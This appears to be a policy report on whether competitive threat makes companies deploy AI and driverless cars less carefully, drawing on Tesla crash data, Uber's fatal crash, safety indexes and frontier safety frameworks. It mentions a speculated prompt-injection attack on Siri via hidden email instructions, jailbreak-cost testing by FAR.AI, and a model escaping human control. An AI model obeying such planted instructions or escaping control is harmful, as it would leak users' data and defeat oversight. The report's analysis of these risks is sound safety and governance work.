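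Zuckerberg expressed a similar fear when defending Meta's spending on AI. In comments quoted by Siegler, he accepted that many companies might be overspending, but said a company that fell behind would be badly placed in the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. He was arguing for taking business risk, which doesn't by itself imply less testing.

### Apple's delayed Siri

Apple was slower than its rivals to adopt generative AI. The threat to its business was also more distant, because people who preferred another company's chatbot could use it on their iPhones. But its managers still saw a danger. In May 2025, Eddy Cue, a senior executive, testified in a court case about Google that people might not need an iPhone in ten years.

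In June 2024, Apple announced a new version of Siri, its voice assistant, that would use a user's messages, emails and other personal information and carry out tasks across apps. It advertised these features with the iPhone 16 that autumn. In March 2025, Apple told the website Daring Fireball that the features would take "longer than we thought" and that it expected to release them "in the coming year".

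Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, explained the delay in interviews that June. He said the company had a working version, but its underlying design couldn't make the features reliable enough for customers. Bloomberg had reported in March that a manager told the Siri team the features worked properly only two thirds to 80% of the time. Apple then had to rebuild the system, and in January 2026 it announced that its next generation of AI would be based on Google's Gemini models.

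None of those explanations is about safety, but an unreliable assistant can be dangerous if it can act across apps. It might, for example, send a private message to the wrong person. The programmer Simon Willison suggested that the delay might also be due to the risk that an attacker could hide instructions in an email and trick Siri into handing over personal information. This was informed speculation, and Apple has not confirmed it.

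Apple was less cautious with its AI-written summaries of phone notifications. These produced false news headlines, including one in December 2024, under the BBC's name, that a murder suspect had shot himself. After the BBC complained, Apple first promised to label the summaries more clearly, then suspended them for news apps in January 2025. Apple had also promised the new Siri features, and used them to sell phones, before it could make them work. Competition may therefore have hurried Siri's marketing more than its release.

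Waiting embarrassed Apple and led customers to sue, but it apparently lost the company few sales. iPhone revenue rose from about $201 billion in Apple's 2024 financial year to about $210 billion in 2025. In the earlier example, a company with a business outside the race benefits from skipping tests only if doing so noticeably improves its chance of keeping that business. Apple's managers had little reason to think that releasing a faulty Siri would keep people buying iPhones. Google's managers could more easily believe that a few months' delay would drive users away, because anyone can change search engines in seconds.

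### Other explanations

Besides facing different threats, Google, Meta and Apple differ in who controls them. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders together hold a majority at Alphabet, while Apple has no controlling shareholder. Founder control might explain some of the risks these companies took, because a founder with a majority can overrule safety staff without fearing dismissal by other shareholders. The reports about Meta fit this explanation well, since employees repeatedly attributed decisions to Zuckerberg. Bard fits it less well, because Gennai described a decision by a group of executives. Founder control also can't explain why Google's standards changed in December 2022, since its founders had held their votes for years.

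Company culture explains much of the difference between Meta and Apple. Meta's motto was once "Move fast and break things", while Apple has often entered markets late with more polished products. Staw and colleagues proposed that threatened organisations fall back on their habits, which would lead Meta to hurry and Apple to wait. The New Mexico verdict also concerned conduct on Facebook and Instagram unrelated to any threat from AI, which suggests that Meta's treatment of young users had deeper causes than that threat. Google doesn't fit the pattern, because it abandoned its usual caution about chatbots.

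Some of these mistakes may have happened because nobody could predict how people would use such a new technology. Horwitz told Hendrix that the industry had no agreed rules for what a company's own chatbot may say, and OpenAI, a challenger, also misjudged an update that made GPT-4o more flattering. Unfamiliarity is a reasonable explanation for the glue on pizza, but a poor one for Bard and Meta's companions, because employees at Google and Meta had warned about the danger in advance. The Journal also found that none of Meta's largest competitors offered romantic role-play.

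Horwitz also suggested that companies had invested so much in AI that they were releasing products quickly to find out which uses would make money. A company that wasn't threatened might do the same if it saw a large enough opportunity. The wish to copy Character.AI's success with young people could come from either the threat or the opportunity, and Zuckerberg's remark about Snapchat and TikTok reflects some of both.

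The evidence may also be misleading because, as with the 737 MAX, outsiders mostly learn about internal warnings after something has gone wrong. New Mexico's lawyers chose which messages to file, and unhappy employees are more likely to call a journalist. Suppose a company overrules its reviewers in ten launches a year, both before and after a rival appears. If the press hears about one of those cases the year before and five the year after, because the products have become famous, the company will seem to have grown careless even though it overrules its reviewers as often as it did before.

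That objection is weaker for Google than for Meta, since Google's employees described a change in the release standards themselves. The objection also applies to cases of restraint. Apple had already advertised the new Siri, so the public knows that the company held it back. When a threatened company cancels an unannounced product after a bad test, its staff have little reason to leak the news, and no lawsuit makes its emails public.

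## What have carmakers, ride-hailing companies and publishers done with AI under pressure?

Driverless cars leave a better record of harm than chatbots do, because American companies must report their crashes to a federal regulator.

Tesla is the clearest example of a threatened incumbent among carmakers. Its deliveries fell for the second year in a row in 2025, by 9% to 1.64 million cars, and BYD of China overtook it as the largest maker of electric cars. Condon (2026) attributes the 2025 fall to foreign competition, expiring tax breaks and customers' anger at the politics of Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. Sales picked up in early 2026, but third-quarter deliveries were down again, by 2.1% from a year earlier. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* that operating profit fell by 56% as spending on AI rose.

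Tesla, however, was not close to bankruptcy. It had $45.4 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a Chinese report on the same results. Like Google, Tesla had a main business in trouble and plenty of money for testing.

Tesla is betting on robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers without a driver, and opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. That November, shareholders approved a pay plan worth up to $1 trillion for Musk, with about 75% in favour, Asianet Newsable reported. The plan has 12 targets for Tesla's market value and 12 for its operations, and Verdict lists one million robotaxis in commercial service among them. This gives Musk a reason to expand the service quickly, but it can't explain why Tesla started the service, which opened five months before the vote.

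### A small service with large promises

Tesla's Austin robotaxi service began in June 2025 with a few Model Y cars, each carrying an employee as a safety monitor. Musk said it would be available to half the US population by the end of that year, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. He also projected 500 robotaxis in Austin alone. Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026, but by June only 14 of its cars across all cities were running without one, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running*.

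Musk has given a commercial reason for going slowly. In a call transcript published by AllMind, he said injuring even one person would make headlines worldwide and lead regulators to clamp down at once. A company counting on robotaxis to replace its car profits therefore has a strong reason to avoid injuries. The software may also not have been ready, since Musk later said Tesla was waiting for a new version before expanding. Whatever the reason, Tesla took much more business risk than safety risk in Austin during the first year.

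### Crashes per mile

By mid-January 2026, Tesla's robotaxis had crashed 14 times in an estimated 800,000 paid miles, or about once every 57,000 miles. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, compared this rate with two figures for human drivers.

| Source of the human figure | Miles per crash | Crashes expected in 800,000 miles | Tesla's 14 crashes as a multiple |
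|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, for minor collisions | 229,000 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Federal estimate | 500,000 | 1.6 | 8.8 |

Fourteen crashes is a small sample, but chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The 95% confidence interval for Tesla's rate runs from one crash every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000.

The larger problem is that the figures cover different sets of crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, makes companies report crashes that happen while an automated driving system is on or shortly after it switches off, and the reports include bumps at 1 mph. NHTSA has estimated that human drivers don't tell the police about roughly 60% of minor crashes that damage only property.

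For nearly a year, nobody outside Tesla and the regulator could tell how serious the robotaxi crashes were, because Tesla marked every description as confidential business information. No other operator of driverless cars did this. Tesla argued that competitors could use the details to judge its progress. In May 2026 it released all 17 descriptions it had filed up to March, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* printed them in full. The crashes fall into four groups.

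| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla while it was stopped or moving slowly | 8 |
| The Tesla hit an object or a parked vehicle while its software was driving | 6 |
| A remote employee drove the Tesla into an object | 2 |
| A dog ran into the Tesla | 1 |

The secrecy had made the service look more dangerous than it was. Tesla may have been protecting commercial information, as it said, so the redactions alone are weak evidence that it was careless.

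All eight crashes in the second and third groups happened by the end of January, so Tesla's cars hit something about once every 100,000 miles. That rate still isn't comparable with the 229,000 miles for human drivers, because the human figure presumably includes drivers whom somebody else hit. Every Tesla also had a monitor in the car, who may have prevented other crashes.

Counts that ignore mileage are even less useful. By June 2026, Tesla had reported 18 incidents and Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, about 697. But Waymo ran roughly 3,000 cars, while trackers had seen only 31 of Tesla's in the previous week. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many cars they run or how far those cars drive, which Senator Markey's office (2026) complained about in a letter to the agency. Outsiders therefore depend on the mileage companies choose to publish.

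The latest count comes from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla that uses the federal data. By the end of September 2026, the robotaxis had crashed 43 times, including 24 times with no monitor on board. Those 24 crashes happened over nearly 2 million miles, about one every 80,000 miles. The newsletter emphasises that driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. But on its July earnings call, Tesla had reported only 380,000 paid miles without a monitor, so the mileage grew even faster than the crashes. The crash rate probably fell, unless the two mileage figures cover very different trips.

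Remote driving is a more specific worry. In five of the 43 crashes, an employee was driving the car remotely, usually because it had got stuck. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

### Software in customers' cars

Far more people are exposed to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the software Tesla sells to owners of its cars, who must watch the road and be ready to take over. It had 1.74 million subscribers in September 2026, 67% more than a year earlier. In July, Tesla reported 236 crashes involving its driver-assistance systems, the most in any month, and four were fatal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). Two months later, the federal records of such crashes still had details blacked out (Hill and Parkinson, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*).

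Motorhead's figures imply that crashes in which airbags inflated rose by about 170% in the first nine months of 2026, to 950. More subscribers should mean more crashes, but the number of subscribers grew much more slowly. People may also be using the software more, particularly in cities, where driving is harder. Without knowing how many miles people drove with the software, it is hard to know whether it has become more dangerous.

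Tesla's executives have said that a car using the software is ten times safer than one driven by a person. Senator Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal objected to the comparison for several reasons. Tesla counted its own crashes only when airbags inflated, but compared them with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, many of which are milder. It compared its fairly new cars with the average American car, which is older and has fewer safety features. It also left out crashes that happened more than five seconds after the software switched off, while NHTSA uses a 30-second cutoff. All three choices make the software look safer. Tesla has a clear incentive to make the claim, because subscriptions are among the few parts of its business that are growing. Drivers who believe the claim may pay less attention.

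### The Cybercab inquiry

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. US carmakers certify their own vehicles. In its notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), NHTSA asks what evidence Tesla relied on and whether Tesla had decided that some safety standards don't apply to a car without manual controls. NHTSA estimates the number of vehicles at 1,000.

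Tesla could have applied for an exemption, but the law limits exempt models to 2,500 vehicles a year, far too few for its plans. Zoox had certified its own vehicle in much the same way in 2022, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken*. It argued with NHTSA for about two years before agreeing to seek an exemption, which it received in summer 2026. Zoox's owner, Amazon, was under no comparable threat, so companies in trouble aren't the only ones that read the rules boldly. Unlike Zoox, though, Tesla started charging passengers before the regulator had settled the matter.

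NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions. Tesla answered them, but the public version of its reply contains no information, according to Rivers (2026) in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. By mid-November the Cybercab had been in eight reported crashes. Four involved driverless cars in Austin and four involved versions with a steering wheel and a human supervisor, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Most were minor, but one sent someone to hospital. NHTSA is also considering a petition, based on three videos, about the robotaxis allegedly speeding in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries connected with the petition.

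### Uber and Waymo

Uber hurried its driverless programme, and it went badly. In 2016, its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, told Bloomberg that developing a driverless car was "basically existential for us". If Google could offer rides without paying drivers, Uber couldn't match its prices. Uber was growing fast at the time but lost about $4.5 billion in 2017, so it depended on investors' confidence in its future.

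On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the category changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict where she was going. Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. With 1.2 seconds left, the software predicted a collision, but Uber had built in a one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had fitted to the car, so that the two systems wouldn't interfere.

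The test driver was supposed to make up for these gaps, but was looking at a phone. The board named that as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its test drivers, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It further blamed Arizona's lax oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. The driverless unit had no safety division and no manager responsible only for safety.

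The board did not list competition among the causes, but there is evidence that the unit was under pressure. The New York Times reported that it was behind on its goals and was preparing a demonstration ride for Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who had considered closing it. As with Bard, someone inside the company had seen the danger. Five days before the crash, a manager, Robbie Miller, emailed executives to warn that the cars were hitting things every 15,000 miles. He recommended restoring the second crew member and taking most of the fleet off the road.

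Uber's later conduct counts against a simple link between threat and carelessness. Robotaxis threatened its business as much in 2019 as in 2017, but when Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car and left Volvo's emergency braking on. In 2020, after the pandemic had cut demand for rides, it sold its self-driving unit. A public disaster and a change of leadership apparently affected Uber's decisions more than the threat did.

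Waymo took much longer, starting as a Google project in 2009 and opening a fully driverless service to the public only in 2020. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. By the company's own estimate, they had 80% fewer crashes causing injury, and 91% fewer causing serious injury, than human drivers would have had. Injury crashes are a better basis for comparison than all crashes because people are more likely to report them. But David Zipper of MIT, quoted in Grzelewski's *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (2026), thinks nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is safer than the same trip with a human driver. Waymo's cars have also illegally passed stopped school buses, and one struck a child near a school in January 2026, causing minor injuries.

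Alphabet's money may have allowed Waymo to be patient, but Waymo was also the leader, had started years before Uber and had no older business to defend. Comparing it with Uber doesn't show which of these mattered. Cruise also had a rich parent, General Motors, but deployed its cars aggressively.

### Publishers, teachers and consultants

AI threatens newspapers and homework services, but it also gives them a cheap way to make their products. The harm from using it badly has mostly been errors and lost trust, so these cases are weak evidence about more serious safety risks.

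Gannett, a large American newspaper chain, had about $1 billion of debt, and its revenue fell by roughly 10% in 2023. That August, its papers published automated reports of school sports matches that repeated the same odd phrases. One report still had the template's placeholders where the teams' nicknames should have been. Any editor who read it would have noticed, so Gannett had evidently saved money on checking as well as writing. Gannett stopped using the tool after readers mocked the reports. Like the newspapers that Gilbert studied, it had used a new technology to make more of a familiar product.

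The Washington Post ignored a clearer warning when it launched podcasts in December 2025 in which AI-generated voices discussed the day's articles. According to the news site Semafor, between 68% and 84% of the scripts had failed to meet the paper's standards in three rounds of internal tests, and the testers had doubted that small changes to the instructions would help. The Post described the podcasts as experimental, and its journalists soon found invented quotations and comments presented as the paper's own position. The paper had reportedly lost about $100 million in 2024, but its owner, Jeff Bezos, could easily have paid for more testing, so a shortage of money isn't a good explanation for the decision to launch.

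Financially healthy companies have made similar mistakes. In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm charged the government about A$440,000 for a report that cited nonexistent academic works and included a made-up quotation from a judge. The report was about a computer system that penalises welfare recipients, so bad advice could have hurt people with little money. Deloitte later corrected the report, repaid part of the fee and disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model. The government said the recommendations hadn't changed. Consultancies may have reason to fear AI, but Deloitte's worldwide revenue grew by about 5% that year.

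Chegg, which sells homework help to students, was more threatened than any of these companies but moved more slowly. Its shares lost almost half their value in one day in May 2023, after it admitted that it was gaining fewer new customers because of ChatGPT. It had announced an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 two weeks earlier, but took most of the year to give subscribers AI help, while stressing that its library of answers by human experts would keep the results accurate. Its revenue fell from $767 million in 2022 to $618 million in 2024. Free chatbots were already good enough for many students, so a faster launch might not have prevented the decline. Chegg might also have been slow simply because the work was difficult.

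### Pressure or habit?

If the threat made these companies less careful, their conduct should have changed when it arrived. That change is hard to find at Tesla, which was already promising too much and letting customers try unfinished software before its sales fell. Musk predicted in 2019 that a million robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Tesla first gave customers a test version of Full Self-Driving in October 2020, and its deliveries grew by 36% that year. Falling sales better explain how much money Tesla now puts into robotaxis, and perhaps its unwillingness to accept a limit of 2,500 Cybercabs a year.

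Uber had similar habits. It had launched its ordinary taxi service in many cities without waiting for permission, and in December 2016 it put self-driving test cars on San Francisco streets without the permit California required. The state revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber sent them to Arizona. But Uber's fear of Google was also well established by then, so, unlike at Tesla, we can't tell from the dates whether habit or fear of Google explains what it did.

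The technology site CNET began publishing AI-written guides to personal finance in November 2022, before ChatGPT threatened anyone's business. It later corrected 41 of the 77 articles. One gave a year's interest on $10,000 at 3% as $10,300 instead of $300. CNET's owner, Red Ventures, made money when readers of such guides signed up for credit cards and other products, so it had reason to want as many articles as possible whether or not its business was under threat.

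Pressure better explains the Washington Post's podcasts, because the Post departed from its usual practice. It tested the scripts against its own standard and published them after most had failed, much as Google did when it released Bard. But newspapers had been losing money for two decades before chatbots appeared, so the pressure on the Post didn't come mainly from AI.

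## Are AI developers that lag behind less careful than the leaders?

AI developers with weaker models generally get lower safety scores than the leaders. However, the scores partly reflect how much a company discloses, and the three lowest-scoring companies are young and have no older business to defend. The leaders have also loosened their written commitments, partly because of what competitors might do.

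### The AI Safety Index

The most detailed comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI. It grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, governance, and information sharing. The institute gathered public documents, test results and press reports up to 3 June 2026, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. A company's overall score is its average across the six areas, with an A worth 4, a C worth 2 and an F worth 0.

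The winter scores below come from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which covered eight companies.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
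| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | – |

The institute chose the companies partly by their position on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. On 11 April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable, but the institute kept it in the Index because it was still investing heavily in research. DeepSeek came eighth for safety. The institute also wanted at least one European company, which may be why it added the French company Mistral. Mistral came last. The bottom of the safety ranking therefore fits the idea that developers that lag behind are less careful.

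The top three developers rank in a different order on capability than on safety. The next table compares their winter safety scores with two measures of the models they had released by December 2025.

| Company | Safety score | Coding score | Professional tasks done at least as well as by human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 60 | 59.6% |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 62 | 70.9% |
| Google | 2.08 | 62 | 53.3% |

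The coding scores in *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* come from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the figures for professional tasks in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) come from OpenAI's own benchmark. Google's new model, Gemini 3, also led most of Arena's categories that month (*OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*), but Google had the lowest safety score of the three. Capability separates the leading group from the rest, but it doesn't predict which of the leaders is the most careful.

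### Why laggards might score worse

A low score can mean that a company is careless or that it discloses little, and the institute accepts that it often can't tell which. Disclosure could affect the rankings considerably. Meta answered the survey in the summer but not in the winter, while xAI did the reverse. Between the two editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

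The rankings also make small differences look large. In the winter, only 0.07 points separated xAI, Z.ai and Meta. Meta's winter score would have earned fourth place in the summer, because the scores of the companies just above it fell.

Legal requirements may explain part of the pattern. The five companies with published safety frameworks are all American, and they updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The three Chinese companies and Mistral have no published frameworks. The institute thinks the framework ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own choices.

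Another possible explanation is that several of the laggards publish their models' weights. Anyone who has the weights can retrain a model to remove its safeguards, and one of the 37 indicators covers protection against this. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open models, and that its customers can add the safety controls they need. But *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open models also did worst in a separate comparison of how AI systems behave when they act on their own. A company with a weaker model may publish the weights because it would struggle to sell access to it. If so, openness would be one way that falling behind increases safety risk.

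A successful company can afford more testers, but a careful company may also become successful because customers and researchers trust it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research group, describes this advantage. The Index covers nine companies and has two comparable editions, which is too little data to distinguish between these possibilities.

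The graders' opinions also affect the scores, and Axios notes that several graders are worried about advanced AI. One area of the Index covers plans for controlling such systems, so a company whose leaders think the danger is exaggerated will lose marks even if its current products are safe.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI avoids the problem of disclosure by testing models directly. It measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make each of four models reliably help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. The attacker would need less than $300 for either xAI's Grok 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. These results match the order of the Index, which suggests that its grades measure more than disclosure. But Google could afford safeguards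 as strong as OpenAI's, so a shortage of money can't explain Google's result.

### Meta, xAI and the other challengers

Meta was the only company whose score rose, although it was trying to catch up with the leaders and its score should have fallen if lagging made it less careful. It improved most in information sharing and in its safety framework, which now describes risks in more detail. But its grade for current harms, the area closest to safety risk, fell from D+ to D−. The graders mentioned its record on children's safety and its sexual companion chatbots. Two new indicators in that area, on major incidents and military use, may explain part of the fall. Still, Meta's written policies appear to have improved more than its treatment of users.

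xAI is easier to reconcile with the idea that laggards are careless, but it isn't a threatened incumbent. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and it had no older business to lose. The graders found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Its framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but no procedure connects crossing one to a decision about release. xAI received an F for current harms after reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to generate child sexual abuse material and fake nude images of real people. Its overall score fell mainly because of lower grades for governance and information sharing, so its failure to answer the survey probably accounts for some of the drop.

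The six younger companies have an average score of 1.21, and the three that belong to established groups (Google, Meta and Alibaba) average 1.40. That difference means little because the younger companies' scores range from 0.33 to 2.66. Start-ups have less to lose by hurrying, but the two highest scores belong to Anthropic and OpenAI, which also began without an older business.

### Competitors in written safety policies

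Competition also appears in the leaders' frontier safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and which safeguards each capability triggers. OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, meaning an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A model has a "High" capability if it would significantly increase an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A "Critical" capability would create an unprecedented danger. OpenAI promises not to release either kind of model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

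In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

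The three conditions make the clause much narrower than permission to copy any careless rival, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. Under another part of the framework, OpenAI's reviewers consider the risk that other companies' models already pose when they judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The three conditions don't apply to that judgment.

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published frameworks explicitly or implicitly compared their own risks with those of competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta, for example, counts a model's risk as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without that model. Taken literally, this means a dangerous model could fall below the threshold because a rival's model was equally dangerous. The list includes the three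 leaders and several very rich incumbents, but not xAI, which also had a framework.

Anthropic and OpenAI defended their clauses by arguing that strict safeguards at one company achieve little if people can get a similar model elsewhere without them. None of the frameworks mentions the commercial cost of being stricter than a rival, although Williams and colleagues think companies may worry about it.

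The companies' argument is most plausible for deliberate misuse. Even there, it holds only if attackers know about the less protected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together.

The argument fails for accidents because the harm grows with the number of users. Suppose a chatbot with 10 million users seriously harms one in 10,000 of them, while a rival chatbot with a billion users harms one in a million. Each harms 1,000 people. If the larger company relaxed its safeguards to the smaller one's level, its chatbot would harm 100,000. OpenAI's clause doesn't cover everyday accidents like these, but the same reasoning applies to loss of human control over AI, which its framework does cover. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping control, a second equally risky model nearly doubles the total risk.

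Companies rarely know all the safeguards on a competitor's model, and Williams and colleagues suggest that commercial pressure could make them underestimate those safeguards. Each company might then accept a small increase in risk because another had already done so. If six companies in turn each raised the overall risk by 10%, it would rise by 77% in total.

A clause that allows weaker safeguards doesn't prove that a company has weakened them. But leaders could use these clauses to lower their own standards in response to one careless laggard. A comparison between leaders and laggards would then underestimate the effect of competition, because both groups would have become less careful.

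### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That promise had implied that the company would pause if they didn't. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protecting its models from theft by hostile governments, for example, is now only a recommendation.

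The policy argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this hasn't happened yet, so the company was preparing for pressure it expected.

Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone.

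In an appendix, Anthropic makes some of its caution depend on its lead. If it has a model that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This resembles the race models in which the leader becomes less careful as its lead shrinks. Anthropic also promises to delay if all the competitors with AI models this capable can make a strong safety case and its own safeguards are weaker.

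GovAI's researchers initially disliked the new policy, but became more positive after studying it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But they had doubted Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. They note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and agreed to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. They would rather the company be honest about what it will do than make a promise it wouldn't keep, though they say it still largely evaluates itself. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without disclosing more.

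One of the Index's graders was harsher, judging that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it might pause even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Under the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in those cases, but the decision would still be its own.

Anthropic had the highest safety score and some of the most capable models when it made these changes, so it can't have made them out of desperation at being behind. The changes fit better with a close race in which even the leader believes it would lose its position if it stopped.

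Leading developers sometimes slow down unilaterally. OpenAI paused parts of its development of new models because of the break-in at Hugging Face, shortly before Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (September 2026) described senior people at leading developers who felt unable to slow the race safely on their own. As with Uber after its fatal crash, a visible failure led to more caution even though competition had not eased.

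### OpenAI's code red

OpenAI was a challenger when it launched ChatGPT, but by late 2025 it had a main business of its own to defend. Google released Gemini 3 that November, and ChatGPT was reportedly losing traffic. On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had declared one over ChatGPT three years earlier.

According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including advertising and autonomous agents. OpenAI thus narrowed its focus to its core product, much as threat rigidity theory predicts. Delaying the agents may have temporarily reduced safety risk, because an agent can do damage without anyone approving each step.

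OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1. Sun (2025) cites a report in The Verge that OpenAI had moved the release up from later in the month. Some employees had reportedly asked for more time to improve the model.

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, however, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its timing, according to Kahn. She said the company had been working on the model for many months and releases a model only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety procedures. Some business customers, including Notion and Shopify, had already been testing GPT-5.2 for several weeks, so their tests must have begun before the code red. But they were presumably checking whether the model was useful, not whether it was dangerous.

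None of these accounts describes a safety test that OpenAI skipped or shortened. An earlier launch leaves less time for testing, but OpenAI may already have finished its tests, and the employees who wanted a delay may have been worried about quality rather than safety. Google's lowered release standards are stronger evidence that a threat can make a company less careful.

The Index allows a rough comparison of OpenAI before and after Gemini 3 appeared. The evidence for its winter edition ended on 8 November 2025, before Gemini 3, and the evidence for its summer edition ended six months after the code red. Between the two editions, OpenAI's score fell by 0.03, Anthropic's by 0.01 and Google's by 0.07. If the threat had made OpenAI much less careful than its rivals, its score should have fallen the most, but Google's fell further. However, the institute changed some of its graders and indicators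 between editions, and grades based mainly on published documents could easily miss a few lost days of testing.

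## What could regulators watch for, and what could they do?

A regulator that wants to find careless deployers before they hurt anyone can look for financial pressure on a company or carelessness inside it. Pressure is usually easier to see because listed companies publish their accounts. Carelessness is more closely linked to harm, but much of it happens in meetings that outsiders never hear about.

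### Signs of pressure and signs of carelessness

The first three signs in this table concern pressure and the other five concern conduct.

| Sign | Who can see it | How a company could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Falling revenue in the main business | Anyone, if the company is listed | Report the old business together with a growing one |
| Large debts due soon | Anyone, if the company is listed; otherwise its lenders | Difficult, because auditors check debts |
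| Pay tied to AI milestones | Shareholders, for top executives only | Set the targets for less senior managers |
| Overruled risk reviews | Employees | Stop putting reviews in writing |
| Shortened testing | Employees and outside testers | Count early development work as testing |
| Late safety reports | Anyone | Publish a report on time with little in it |
| Safety staff leaving | Colleagues, and sometimes the public | Use confidentiality agreements |
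| "Experimental" products switched on for everyone | Anyone | Drop the label |

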